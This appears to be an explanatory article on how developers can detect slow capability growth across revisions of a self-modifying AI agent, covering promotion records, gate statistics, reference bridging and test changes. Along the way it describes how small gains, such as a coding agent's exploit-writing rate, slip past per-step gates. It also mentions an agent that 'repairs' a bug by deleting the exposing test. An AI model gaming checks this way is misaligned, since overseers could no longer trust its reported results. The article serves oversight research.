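# Detecting gradual capability growth across successive revisions of an AI agent from its promotion history

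## What is a promotion history, and what is capability accretion?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. It can read files, run programs and call other services, and it continues until it finishes a task or runs out of budget. Developers usually keep revising an agent after they build it, by rewriting its instructions, adding tools or moving it to a newer model. In some systems the agent drafts such changes itself. Each changed version goes through tests, and then a person or a program decides whether to promote it, which means replacing the version in use with the new one. A promotion history is the ordered record of the versions proposed, their test results, the promotion decisions, and which earlier version each one was based on.

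Developers usually make these decisions one change at a time, by checking whether the new version is better than the one it would replace, or at least no worse. A long series of small changes can pass every such comparison and still produce an agent that does things the first version could not do. Capability accretion is a name for this kind of growth, which is small at every step but large in total. Whether anyone can detect it afterwards depends a good deal on what the developer recorded at the time.

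### A small coding agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that repairs bugs in its software. A language model chooses each action. The harness around the model consists of the system prompt, the tools for reading and editing files and running tests, a file of notes on past repairs, the permissions (one directory, no network), and the control code that feeds results back to the model and stops the run after forty steps. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, defines the harness similarly, as the software that turns a model's requests into effects and feeds back the results. The agent is the model and the harness together, since a change to either can alter what the agent can do.

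A revision is one fixed, identifiable version of the whole agent. Even adding a single tool, such as one that searches the repository's change log, creates a new revision. A new revision is a candidate until someone accepts it, and the revision in use at the time is its predecessor. The candidate must pass the gate, a set of tests and rules, before it is put into use. For example, the gate might require the candidate to repair at least as many of 200 held-back bugs as its predecessor did, and to get every repair right on a list of those its predecessor got right. The evaluator is the person, program or model that produces the test scores.

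An auditor is a checker, independent of the search for improvements, that tests safety, authority and the evaluator's own results. For example, it checks whether the coding agent can now write outside its directory, or whether it "repairs" a bug by deleting the test that exposed it. The auditor's independence matters because whoever proposes changes sees the evaluator's scores and, on purpose or not, starts to work towards them. Eisenach and colleagues use a similar separation for single actions, where one model proposes a risky call and another, which has no tools, judges it.

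Finally, the company needs a watched capability, meaning one whose growth somebody wants to notice or limit, whether or not the developer wants that growth. In this example, the coding agent's watched capability is finding a security flaw in unfamiliar code and writing a working exploit for it. Nobody at the company is trying to improve this, but better search of the code base, longer runs and a file of notes on past bugs could plausibly help with exploits as well as repairs.

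### Capability accretion

Let p₀ be the first revision's true success rate on tasks that call for the watched capability, and let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the rates after each of n promotions, with the same kind of tasks and the same budget throughout. The gain at promotion i is dᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. The developer sets a flag level t, the gain in a single step that would trigger a review, and a limit T, the total growth it will accept without one. Capability accretion has taken place when

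dᵢ < t for every i, and d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ > T.

Each gain starts where the previous one ended, so the gains sum to pₙ − p₀, the difference between the last revision and the first. Some gains may be zero or negative. Since every gain is below t, the total can exceed T only after more than T/t promotions, so a lower flag level delays the breach but doesn't rule it out.

In a hypothetical example, each revision of the coding agent attempts 400 exploit tasks, drawn independently from the same large pool. The first revision has a true success rate of 20%, or 80 tasks on average. Each of 12 promotions adds one percentage point, or four tasks, so the rate after the twelfth is 32%, or 128 tasks. With a flag level of 5 points and a limit of 10, no promotion comes near the flag, but the total gain passes the limit at the eleventh promotion, when the rate reaches 31%. Nobody observes these true rates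 directly. A rate measured on 400 tasks has a standard error of about two points at the 20% level, so the scores in the company's record would scatter around the steady climb and would sometimes fall when ability had risen.

"Capability accretion" is not an established term. The nearest phrase in work on agents is "cumulative drift", which *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says can return when a developer replaces a fixed reference revision without comparing the new one with the old. The paper's theorem limits how much worse an agent may get, but not how much better. Other terms describe gradual losses. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, borrow "bio-creep" from drug statistics to describe how medical software can gradually deteriorate through repeated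 approved updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes "safety erosion through selection", in which selection for performance removes tools that validate inputs or check permissions because they take time to run. This happens over many generations, with no single catastrophic event.

All three concern something getting worse. The arithmetic of accretion is the same with the sign reversed, but developers have less incentive to look for the cause of a slow gain than of a slow loss, because a gain looks like the project is going well.

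Four other things can resemble accretion in a record, and one is a single jump. If a new model takes the coding agent from 20% to 32% in one promotion, the total growth is the same, but the jump should trigger the 5-point flag and there is one change to investigate. Real histories can contain both, with jumps when the model changes and slow growth in the harness between them.

Loss of performance is another, and it can occur even when there is a net gain. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) follows successive versions of a game-playing agent and counts the positions on which each version passes. One evolved version passed on 522 positions where the original had failed and failed on 139 where the original had passed, a net gain of 383. Two later versions only lost passes, which the paper calls loss-only drift. The net figures alone would show a rise and then a fall, but not the 139 losses within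 the rise.

Score inflation is a rise in score without a matching rise in ability. It happens when changes fit the specific test questions or when the evaluator becomes more lenient. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes repairs for an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. In one run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the questions used to develop the repair and by 4 points on held-out questions. A promotion history that used the first figure would show more than four times the growth that carried over to new questions.

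Growth in authority is a change in what the agent is allowed to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. *L3M* states the rule "Capability grows; authority does not." An agent may write itself new tools, but the harness admits each one only under the permissions the agent already holds. Authority can also grow while capability stays the same. If the company gives the coding agent network access, the agent's success rate on a sealed exploit test may not change, but it could now do more harm. The success rate doesn't measure that increase, so the record has to list permissions separately.

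### What the record must hold

Detecting accretion means comparing revision 12 with revision 0, and perhaps nobody planned that comparison when revision 0 was in use. The record therefore has to contain enough information to answer questions its keepers did not anticipate. Nine fields hold most of the information needed for a later comparison.

| Field | For the coding agent | What goes wrong without it |
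|---|---|---|
| Identity of model and harness | Model version; exact contents of prompt, tools, notes, permissions and control code | Nobody can rebuild the revision or be sure which one earned a score |
| Parent revision | Revision 7 descends from revision 6 | Gains from separate branches end up in one total |
| Change made | The exact difference from the parent | A rise has a date but no cause |
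| Evaluator version | Scoring program or judge model, its instructions, the pass rule | A lenient judge looks like an able agent |
| Task set | The tasks themselves, or the pool and the method of drawing | Easier tasks pass for growth, and harder ones conceal it |
| Run budget | Steps, tokens, time and attempts per task | A longer run passes for greater skill |
| Per-task results | The outcome of every attempt | Gains and losses cancel inside an average |
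| Auditor findings | What the auditor tested, what it found, what it could not test | An unaudited history looks the same as a clean one |
| Rejected candidates | All of the above, with the reason for rejection | Nobody can judge the gate, or see what the search had already reached |

The first field is hard to fill when a company reaches its model through a provider's servers, because the provider can change the model without announcing it. Nakajima lists these silent updates among the reasons the same request can produce different answers even with sampling randomness turned off. The model name therefore doesn't fully identify the model, and the date of each test run is also part of the evidence.

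The harness has a similar problem. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies every component by family, name and version. It archives the exact contents of each admitted version and rejects different contents under an existing version number. Otherwise, an evaluation can refer to a component that someone has since replaced. It also distinguishes whether a version is in the archive, whether it is active now, and whether evidence justified keeping it. A candidate can become provisionally active before anyone has tested how well it works, so a list of active components may include some that have not been promoted.

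Task sets change for good reasons. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, compiles its tests from the current company policy, so a candidate may be tested on different tasks from its ancestors. This makes sense for deciding whether to promote the candidate, which has to apply the current refund rules, but scores from different policy periods do not measure the same thing. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) quantifies the shift between adjacent steps as the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two task distributions assign to the same set of tasks. This distance can be estimated only if the tasks were kept.

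*CARE* also shows why one summary score is not enough. It averages two results, accuracy in simulation and the share of inspected cases without a fault, and promotes a candidate whose average at least equals the deployed version's. *CARE* acknowledges that this can allow a small loss on one result if there is a larger gain on the other. With results for each task, a developer can run stricter checks later. The regression guard in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays every earlier test case under all currently active rules, because faults can emerge as changes accumulate even if each change passed on its own. The check fails if any case has dropped by a set amount on any metric, even if other results have improved. It relies on stored results for each case and looks only for drops, but a developer could use the same results to look for rises.

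The change itself is the most obvious thing for a promotion history to record. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which revises the harness of agents that operate graphical interfaces, records more than most. Its ledger keeps the edit, the predictions made for it, the score changes, a verdict from each task on whether the prediction held, and the decision. A later reader can then check whether a change did what its author expected. An edit that raised scores for some other reason is a good place to start looking for unintended growth.

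*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey dated 2 October 2026, gives the fullest advice on evaluators and rejections. It recommends that developers version the evaluator alongside the agent, keep the records of candidates and rejections, and test with a fixed set of safety probes. Versioning the evaluator matters because some systems let it change together with the agent, and a higher score may then reflect a new criterion. The survey also recommends that the gate record, for each decision, the candidates considered, the evidence for and against them, any change in authority and scope, and any counterexample that the decision left out. Each record shows a local change, and a sequence of records, with the reasons for each selection, can show whether local choices add up to drift.

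Chen and colleagues also propose a measure called negative-evidence coverage, which is the share of observed safety-relevant failures, refusals, corrections and near misses that a system kept or consulted when choosing updates. They do not present it as an established metric, and the survey does not test whether teams that follow the advice detect drift sooner.

Independent evidence shows that gates make many mistakes, so their rejections carry information. In the experiments of *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The verdict at selection time agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. The candidates such a gate rejects will include good ones, and a record that omits them gives no way to estimate how many. *SHE* (2026), a method that evolves safety harnesses, keeps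 its rejected candidates as negative evidence. Some of them improved a single metric but failed the joint criterion of safety and usefulness. Such candidates are worth tracking when monitoring a capability, since a rejected revision that wrote exploits well shows what the search can already produce.

### Three published record systems

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a registry in which each agent version has a record and moves through five states: draft, approved, published, deprecated and retired. No version advances without evaluation evidence, and publication also needs a human signature. The record names the model, the tools and the evaluator, and includes two lineage fields, "supersedes" and "superseded_by". When a team upgrades the model, the new version gets its own record with a link to the old one, and the registry keeps the old record for audit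 after the old version is retired. A reader could follow these links back from the current revision to the first, which a plain catalogue of versions does not allow.

The demonstration is small, with six agents, 15 single-turn test cases, nine longer conversations and mock data. The example record leaves both lineage fields empty. It shows the latest scores and a count of 12 evaluations but not the 12 results, although the paper says elsewhere that the record stores the full score history. Kang and Wang also list one agent as passing its initial gates with a correctness score of 0.80, although their stated minimum for those gates is 0.90. Perhaps another rule applied. A "pass" is hard to interpret later unless the threshold is recorded with it.

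*FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings with the US securities regulator and records its history skill by skill. A skill is a written instruction with conditions for its use, a version number and a status. To be promoted, a skill must raise accuracy on the type of error it targets, keep every correct answer on a protected set correct, and stay inactive on questions outside its scope. The registry keeps the test results for each version, including inactive ones, and the failures that led to it. Over 12 rounds the system promoted six of 33 proposed skills, and the share of answers not fully correct on a 200-question monitoring set fell from 20.0% to 12.5%.

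That is a slow rise of 7.5 points over six promotions, but the skill registry alone cannot explain it. During the same 12 rounds, the team also changed how the system chose among skills and upgraded the method of diagnosing errors. The registry's history therefore covers only part of what changed in the agent. Ma and colleagues say that the study measures how the deployment improved and does not isolate the effect of the skill text. They also report that the surviving admission logs are incomplete and that nobody staffed the planned review by financial experts, so every decision relied on automatic checks. In the terms used for the coding agent, there was an evaluator but no independent auditor.

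The event log behind Regimes is the most complete of the three. The loop runs on a system that computes the agent's current state from an append-only list of events, so the log automatically includes every diagnosis, proposed repair, gate result, promotion and rejection. Across the five main runs, the language model wrote 44 candidates. One failed a static check of its code, 27 failed on the 50 development questions, two failed on the 100 held-out questions, and 14 were promoted. Two earlier runs, however, had saved only the overall change in held-out accuracy, so replaying their logs could not recover the result for each question. Nakajima fixed this before the main runs.

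Adding up the gains recorded in the log can overstate growth. In one run, four promotions showed gains of 8, 5, 8 and 10 points, a total of 31, but held-out accuracy rose by only 10 points from start to finish. In another, five changes to the prompt showed gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1, but the run ended one point above its start. Nakajima explains that each figure compares the agent with and without its newest repair in fresh test runs, and that later repairs reworked questions that earlier ones had already fixed. This is hard to reconcile with the figures, because gains over successive predecessors should sum to the total, apart from noise. In both runs, the last promotion's gain and its counts of answers fixed and broken exactly match those of the whole run, with 11 fixed and 1 broken in the first run and 7 fixed and 6 broken in the second. This match would be expected if each gain were measured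 from the original starting point, in which case adding the gains counts the same growth several times. Recording which revision each gain was measured against would settle the question.

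## How can every revision pass its gate while the total grows too large?

Whether a gate can detect slow growth depends largely on which earlier revision it compares each candidate with. In the hypothetical coding agent, the true success rate on exploit tasks rises by one percentage point at each of 12 promotions, from 20% to 32%, and the company tests every revision on 400 tasks. If the gate compares each candidate only with its predecessor, it will very probably miss the whole rise. A single comparison of the last revision with the first would probably reveal it.

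### Twelve small steps or one large one

A 20% rate measured on 400 tasks has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or two points. When one measured rate is subtracted from another, their variances add, so the difference between neighbouring revisions has a standard error of about √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. This rises to about 3.3 points by the last promotion, because measured rates vary more as they approach 50%. The true gain at each promotion is one point, only about a third of the standard error of the difference.

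Suppose the gate flags any measured rise of more than three standard errors, about 8.5 points at the start. The true gain is only a third of one standard error, so random error must add about 2.65 standard errors to trigger a flag. The probability of that is about 0.4% at each promotion. Over all 12 promotions, the chance of at least one flag is just under 5%.

The true gain from revision 0 to revision 12 is 12 points. Comparing the two directly still involves only two measured rates, so the standard error is about 3.1 points. The gain is about 3.9 standard errors, so the same flag, set at three standard errors, goes off with a probability of about 82%. That probability rises with each promotion, and is about 16% after the sixth and 73% after the eleventh, when the total first passes the company's limit of 10 points.

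The company could keep the gate that compares each revision only with the previous one, and make it more sensitive with larger tests. It would need about 50,000 tasks per revision, instead of 400, to have the same 82% chance of flagging each one-point step.

A lower flag level doesn't help much either. The 5-point flag in the original example applied to true gains. If the company applied it to measured gains instead, and tested both revisions afresh for each comparison, the probability of at least one flag in 12 comparisons would be about 38% even if the agent never changed. With the slow growth, it would be about 70%. But a reviewer investigating the flagged promotion would find a one-point change, much like the others, and would reasonably attribute the flag to chance.

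Adding up the recorded gains works only if the company tested each revision once and reused that score in the next comparison. The intermediate scores then cancel, and the sum is the last score minus the first. If the company instead ran new tests of both revisions at every promotion, the errors of 24 measured rates accumulate. The total then has a standard error of nearly 11 points, so a true rise of 12 points is hard to distinguish from no change. Trend tests, which use all the scores in order, are another option.

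### Stricter gates do not limit the total

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports that almost all agents that revise themselves keep a change if it raises their score on a small held-out set. ZayxShawn tested this rule on small language models while another model proposed edits to their instructions. When no real improvement was available, the rule still promoted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on fresh questions. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 points. The promotion history of such a run would show a string of apparent successes.

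*PACE* addresses this by running the candidate and its predecessor on the same questions and treating each question that only one of them gets right as a bet. The gate starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and by 0.5 when only the predecessor is right. It promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes as few as eight wins in a row. If the candidate is no better than its predecessor, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. That guarantee covers each decision, not the whole run, so 200 candidates with no improvement could still produce up to ten false promotions on average.

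Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, extend the guarantee to the whole run. They set a total error budget for the run, say 5%, and assign each test a share of it. The shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds the total, however many tests are run. In 76.5% of the runs in one 2,000-run simulation, a quick screen with no confirming test let through at least one change that brought no improvement. With the budget, and given the paper's assumptions about sampling, the probability of ever adopting such a change stays within the chosen total, so with high probability every promotion raises the chosen score.

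A guarantee that a score only goes up is what a developer would want for the main objective, but it is close to the opposite of what one would want for a watched capability. It doesn't limit how far the score may rise, and Wu and colleagues set no ceiling.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a stricter gate can increase total growth. Its gate counts the tasks a candidate newly solves (wins) and newly fails (losses), and promotes the candidate only if the wins reliably outweigh the losses and the losses stay under a cap. With equal weights, eight wins and no losses are enough for promotion, but five wins and three losses are not. The gate was tested in 20 settings, combining five benchmarks with four language models. It reduced the damage to already solved tasks in 19 settings and reached the highest final score in all 20. On one mathematics benchmark, the score was 48.78,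 compared with 34.15 under the usual rule. The gate let real gains accumulate by rejecting changes that did harm or were merely lucky.

The coding agent's gate could be just as strict about bug repair and still miss the growth in exploit ability. A candidate that clearly repairs more bugs will be promoted even if it is also one point better at exploits, and a check for sudden jumps will not stop a gain that small.

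Some gates limit unwanted changes, but they still pass changes just under the limit. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a set of checks for upgrades to robots and similar systems. The checks kept unsafe activations at zero through six rounds in all 15 simulated runs, while the unsafe activation rate for ungoverned upgrades reached 100% by the fourth round. Two candidates with small regressions still passed consistently. One raised the rate of anomalous behaviour by 0.04, just under the threshold of 0.05, and the other lowered a recovery score from 0.82 to 0.76, within the tolerance. If each new version became the standard for judging the next, five steps like the first would raise the anomaly rate by 0.20 without being flagged.

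### Bio-creep and predicate creep

A similar problem arises in medicine with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a chosen margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe bio-creep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next trial, so that efficacy declines over time.

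*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of migraine drugs, explains the gap in the evidence. If drug B is found non-inferior to drug A, and drug C is later found non-inferior to drug B, people tend to assume that C keeps much of the benefit A once showed over a placebo. But no trial has compared C with A or a placebo. The paper recommends basing non-inferiority margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled results, which amounts to keeping a fixed reference.

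Careful margins alone do not solve the problem. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* reports that regulators typically want a margin that preserves at least half of the existing drug's effect. In the worst case, each new drug would be tested against the previous one and keep only half of its effect, leaving an eighth of the original effect after three generations. The paper itself concludes, from a study of registered and published trials, that the choice of margin does not prevent loss of effect on average.

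Drug trials illustrate slow loss, but medical devices are a closer example of capability accretion because the product takes on new uses. Under a US procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. *Left to Their Own Devices* follows a chain of predicates that went from drug screening to cancer diagnosis in two comparisons. A 1995 kit that tests for illicit drugs was the predicate for a 2005 program that helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders. That program was the predicate for a test that identifies where a tumour originated, which regulators cleared in 2008. All three use software to compare a sample with a database.

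*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* adds that a finding of equivalence shows only that a device works at least as well as its predicate and brings no new hazards. If the predicate was flawed, the new device may have the same flaw. The paper cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices were compared with a predicate that had been recalled.

### What should a candidate be compared with?

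Feng and colleagues tested several approval policies in simulations of diagnostic software that receives frequent updates, running each simulation 50 times. They scored the software on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable relative to an earlier model if it lost no more than 0.05 on either measure and improved at least one. The policies differed in which earlier models they compared updates with.

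The table gives the average number of models approved, including the first, and the final specificity. Sensitivity was nearly the same throughout.

| Policy | Requirement for a new model | Steady decline: approved, final score | Rise and fall: approved, final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None can replace the first model | 1.0, 0.79 | 1.0, 0.70 |
| Blind | No test | Not shown | 99.0, 0.71 |
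| Reset | Acceptable relative to the last approved model | 9.9, 0.72 | 3.7, 0.80 |
| Baseline | Acceptable relative to the first model | 2.2, 0.78 | 43.4, 0.75 |
| BAC | Acceptable relative to every approved model | 2.0, 0.78 | 2.9, 0.80 |
| BABR | As BAC, with a more flexible error limit | 1.9, 0.78 | 2.9, 0.80 |

In the steady decline, each proposed model lost 0.025 on one measure, half the margin, and gained 0.0125 on the other, with the two measures alternating between updates. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the model before it, because the loss was within the margin and the other measure had improved. After two updates, however, both measures were 0.0125 lower than before.

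The Reset policy approved about nine of these updates over 200 time steps. By the end, its approved model was about 0.07 below the first model on both measures, more than the 0.05 margin. Each approval lowered the reference, so no single comparison measured the whole loss. Policies that kept the first model in the comparison stopped approving updates after about one.

Comparison with the first model failed in the other simulation because it did not protect later improvements. The proposed models improved for 15 time steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Once quality had risen by about 0.10, a model could lose all of that gain and still pass the comparison with the first. Baseline therefore approved about 43 models, while Reset, BAC and BABR each approved three or four. Baseline's average score over the run was about 0.765, compared with 0.790 for Reset.

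This objection is weaker for an upper limit on a watched capability, because there is no earlier improvement to protect. Suppose the coding agent's exploit rate falls from 20% to 12% after one change and later returns to 20%. A comparison with the first revision shows no net growth, which is a fair description if the company is concerned with how much harm the agent could do. A comparison with every earlier revision would show an eight-percentage-point rise from the lowest one. That might help find the cause, but it does not mean the agent is more dangerous than it was at the start.

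If the aim is to catch any recovery of a capability that the company deliberately removed, the reference should instead be the revision in which the company removed it, since a comparison with the first revision would allow the capability to return.

BAC and BABR did well in both simulations, but the number of comparisons grows with the length of the history. Feng and colleagues reduce that number by testing a candidate against the oldest approved model first and stopping as soon as it fails. They also have to divide a limited allowance for error among the tests. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within any 15 time steps, and it regains allowance as old tests leave that window. With an unlimited window, it would use up its allowance without regaining any, until it could hardly approve any update. For long-lived software, Feng and colleagues suggest that automatic approval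 might need to alternate with full expert reviews every couple of years.

Caution also delayed good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by about 0.04, all the policies that allowed updates finished at about 0.80, but BAC averaged 0.753 over the whole period and Blind averaged 0.790.

BABR introduces another option, a reference that moves only occasionally. It designates some approved models as benchmarks, and each new benchmark must be better than the last. The error allowance grows with the number of benchmarks rather than the number of approvals, because a manufacturer could inflate the approval count by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable relative to the other.

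### Replacing the reference with a bridge test

Developers sometimes have to replace a reference. A provider may withdraw the old model, the old harness may depend on tools that no longer run, or the tasks may become so easy that every revision solves them all. If the developer simply adopts the current revision as the new reference, later comparisons omit any gain or loss since the old one.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, by Subodh Lonkar, proposes a gate with two tests to address this. A candidate must improve on its predecessor on the main objective. On capabilities that the developer wants to protect, it may fall below a fixed reference revision by no more than a set margin. That limit holds for any number of promotions under one reference, because every promoted revision has been compared with the same reference.

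Before replacing the reference, the developer runs a bridge test, which compares the proposed reference directly with the current one. The new reference may be worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Lonkar requires fresh tasks for this test and counts it against the same error budget as the tests of candidates.

Let Q be a revision's true score on a protected capability, A₀ the original reference, and A a revision promoted after K replacements. Let ε be the margin for candidates under the latest reference, and let ρ₁ to ρ_K be the margins of the bridge tests. The cumulative bound is

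Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K).

The proof splits the total change into links, one from each reference to its replacement, starting with the original, and a last one from the latest reference to the current revision. When the links are added, every intermediate reference cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the current revision minus the original reference. The loss across each link is at most that link's margin, so the total loss cannot exceed the sum of the margins.

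The results are uncertain, so Lonkar applies each margin to a confidence bound rather than the measured average. A candidate passes only if the worst loss reasonably consistent with the data is within the margin. Each test gets a smaller share of the error budget than the one before it, and if the total budget is 5%, all the bounds hold at once with at least 95% probability. The shares also allow for the evaluator's errors, which the developer has to measure on separate samples.

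This requires many observations. In one planning example with three metrics and a gap of 0.10 between the true effect and the threshold, the first test needs 84,564 observations for each metric and the hundredth needs 231,929. These figures are conservative because the method assumes very little about the scores, and methods that make more use of the scores' variance could need fewer observations. In the simulations, the gate accepted only 53% to 76% of beneficial candidates with 5,000 observations in each sample. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

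### An upper limit on gains

Lonkar's theorem limits losses. Reversing the signs gives a limit on gains, although this is an adaptation and not a result from the paper. Let u be the most by which a promoted revision may exceed the latest reference on the watched capability, and let v₁ to v_K be the most by which each new reference may exceed the one it replaces. Then

Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≤ u + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K.

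The proof is the same except that each link now has an upper bound. The total gain is at most the current margin plus the sum of the bridge margins. Each replacement of the reference raises this bound, but frequent promotions do not.

Suppose a developer allows each candidate to exceed the reference by up to 0.05 and each new reference to exceed the last by up to 0.02. After ten bridge tests, the permitted total is 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25, so the coding agent could go from solving 20% of exploit tasks to solving 45% while passing every test. This would be accretion again, through references instead of promotions. Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor permits even more growth. With a limit of 0.05 per promotion, 12 promotions could add up to 0.60.

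The sum of the margins therefore needs a cap. With an overall limit of 0.10 and a candidate margin of 0.05, the company can use two bridges at 0.02 each. A third would raise the permitted total to 0.11. At that point the company could compare the agent directly with the original reference, if the reference still runs, since one direct comparison replaces the whole chain of allowances. Otherwise it could do a full review and decide openly whether to accept a higher starting point.

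It could also make each bridge margin half the size of the last. Margins of 0.025, 0.0125 and so on never add up to more than 0.05. But halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, so the tests soon become impractical.

Even the ordinary margins require many tasks. If a gate blocks revisions only on strong evidence of growth, a revision will usually pass a small test, since small tests rarely produce such evidence. Enforcing the upper limit instead requires evidence that growth beyond the margin is unlikely. With 400 tasks per revision, a margin of five points and 95% confidence, an agent whose exploit rate had stayed at 20% would pass only about 55% of the time. With 1,600 tasks it would pass about 97% of the time. For a two-point bridge margin, the same 97% requires 10,000 tasks per revision, and the fifth in the series of halved margins would require about 1.6 million.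 These figures assume separate samples of tasks and ignore the error budget, which would raise the task counts further.

A fixed floor and a fixed ceiling also cannot replace each other. The gates in *PACE*, *SAGE* and *Statistical Gödel Machines* reward growth on whatever score the developer chose. Lonkar's margins prevent a protected capability from falling too far, but they would allow any rise. A watched capability needs its own upper limit, and the gate has to apply it even when the candidate excels at its main job. A candidate that exceeds the limit need not be rejected automatically, since the company's 10-point limit was the growth it would accept without a review.

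*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes adding a ceiling to a gate that rewards improvement. Under its "Two-Gate" rule for systems that change how they learn, a change must improve results on validation data by a set margin and keep the system under a cap on capacity, which is roughly the richness of the set of patterns the system could fit.

They illustrate the need for the cap with a learner that separates examples using polynomial curves and may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever that appears useful. Each increase looks like an improvement, but without a cap the degree can keep rising until there is too little data to tell which curves will work on new examples. Their cap keeps learning reliable, but it would not limit an agent's skill at writing exploits, which can grow greatly without any change in the agent's capacity in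 this sense. Only the structure of their argument carries over. A test of whether each change is an improvement needs a separate limit on where the changes may lead.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* gives a reason to apply the limit to the whole agent. It describes a "capability ratchet", in which agents "almost never" give up the tools, knowledge and permissions they acquire, and older acquisitions can combine with newer ones. In the coding agent, a search tool from revision 3 and a file of notes from revision 9 might together allow an exploit that neither would allow alone. Separate limits on the effect of each would not cover the combination. The paper presents the ratchet as a general property of self-revising systems. "Almost never" is probably too strong for systems whose developers regularly prune unused tools, but the combined effect is a concern even if some capabilities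 are lost.

The upper limit is also easier to defeat than the lower one. A test that fails to bring out everything the agent can do makes a protected capability look worse than it is, which causes a false alarm. With a watched capability, the same failure makes the agent appear safely under its ceiling. An evaluator that scores too harshly has the same effect, so the upper limit needs a correction for evaluator error in the opposite direction from Lonkar's, which guards against scores that are too generous.

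Both versions of the bound also require the same measure and the same distribution of tasks at every link. If the company measured one bridge on simple web applications and the next on operating systems, the sum of the two differences would have no clear meaning. Feng and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which the ranking of the models kept changing over time. The BAC policy, which had worked well before, finished with a specificity of 0.632, while the first model, left unchanged, scored 0.772.

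## How can results from different revisions be compared fairly?

A limit on total growth depends on measurements taken at the start and end of a period, and tests rarely stay the same for as long as an agent is in use. Over a year, the company with the coding agent might add harder exploit tasks, correct a scoring mistake, run its tests through different software, allow longer runs and find better ways to prompt the agent. Any of these can change the agent's score even if the agent itself has not changed.

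Let S(r, m) be the average score of revision r under measurement m, which covers the tasks, scorer, test harness, budget and elicitation effort. The company's record contains S(0, old) and S(12, new), and their difference has two parts:

S(12, new) − S(0, old) = [S(12, new) − S(0, new)] + [S(0, new) − S(0, old)].

The difference between the two revisions' scores on the new test is the agent's growth. The difference between revision 0's scores on the two tests is the effect of changing the test. The record lacks revision 0's score on the new test, S(0, new), so the company has to take revision 0 out of storage and run it on that test. Suppose the record shows 20% for revision 0 on the old test and 38% for the later revision on the new one. If revision 0 gets 26% on the new test, the agent has grown by 12 percentage points and the change of test accounts for the other 6.

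Re-running stored revisions works for every kind of change, as long as they still run. When they don't, the remedy depends on what changed.

### A changed task set

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, enlarged its task suite in January from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time. METR found that the trend in time horizons depends somewhat on which tasks the suite contains. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the old and new versions of the suite separately, so that readers don't mistake a change in the suite for a change in a model.

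A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. In March, METR (2026) recalculated its results without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons moved by 5–10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A group of five research-engineering tasks accounted for almost all of the difference. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of attempts, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a small number of tasks can affect the result.

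A developer can compare versions of a test using only anchor tasks, which stay unchanged from one version to the next. The results are less precise because they come from fewer tasks. If the coding agent's old and new tests share only 100 of their 400 tasks, the standard error of each measured rate doubles, from about two percentage points to four. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) avoids this loss by keeping every task. It runs a fresh system with each successive harness on all the tasks introduced so far, and reports performance on new and earlier tasks separately. Separate reporting is necessary because the average over all tasks would rise or fall with the difficulty of the newly added ones.

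A task can also change while its text stays the same. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a revised version of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The revision had fixed 28 of them because outside software had changed, resource limits were unsuitable or instructions did not match the tests. An anchor task that downloads a software package is sure to stay the same only if the developer stores the package too.

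### A changed scorer

METR also corrected its scoring in March. It models the probability that an AI model completes a task taking a person time t as
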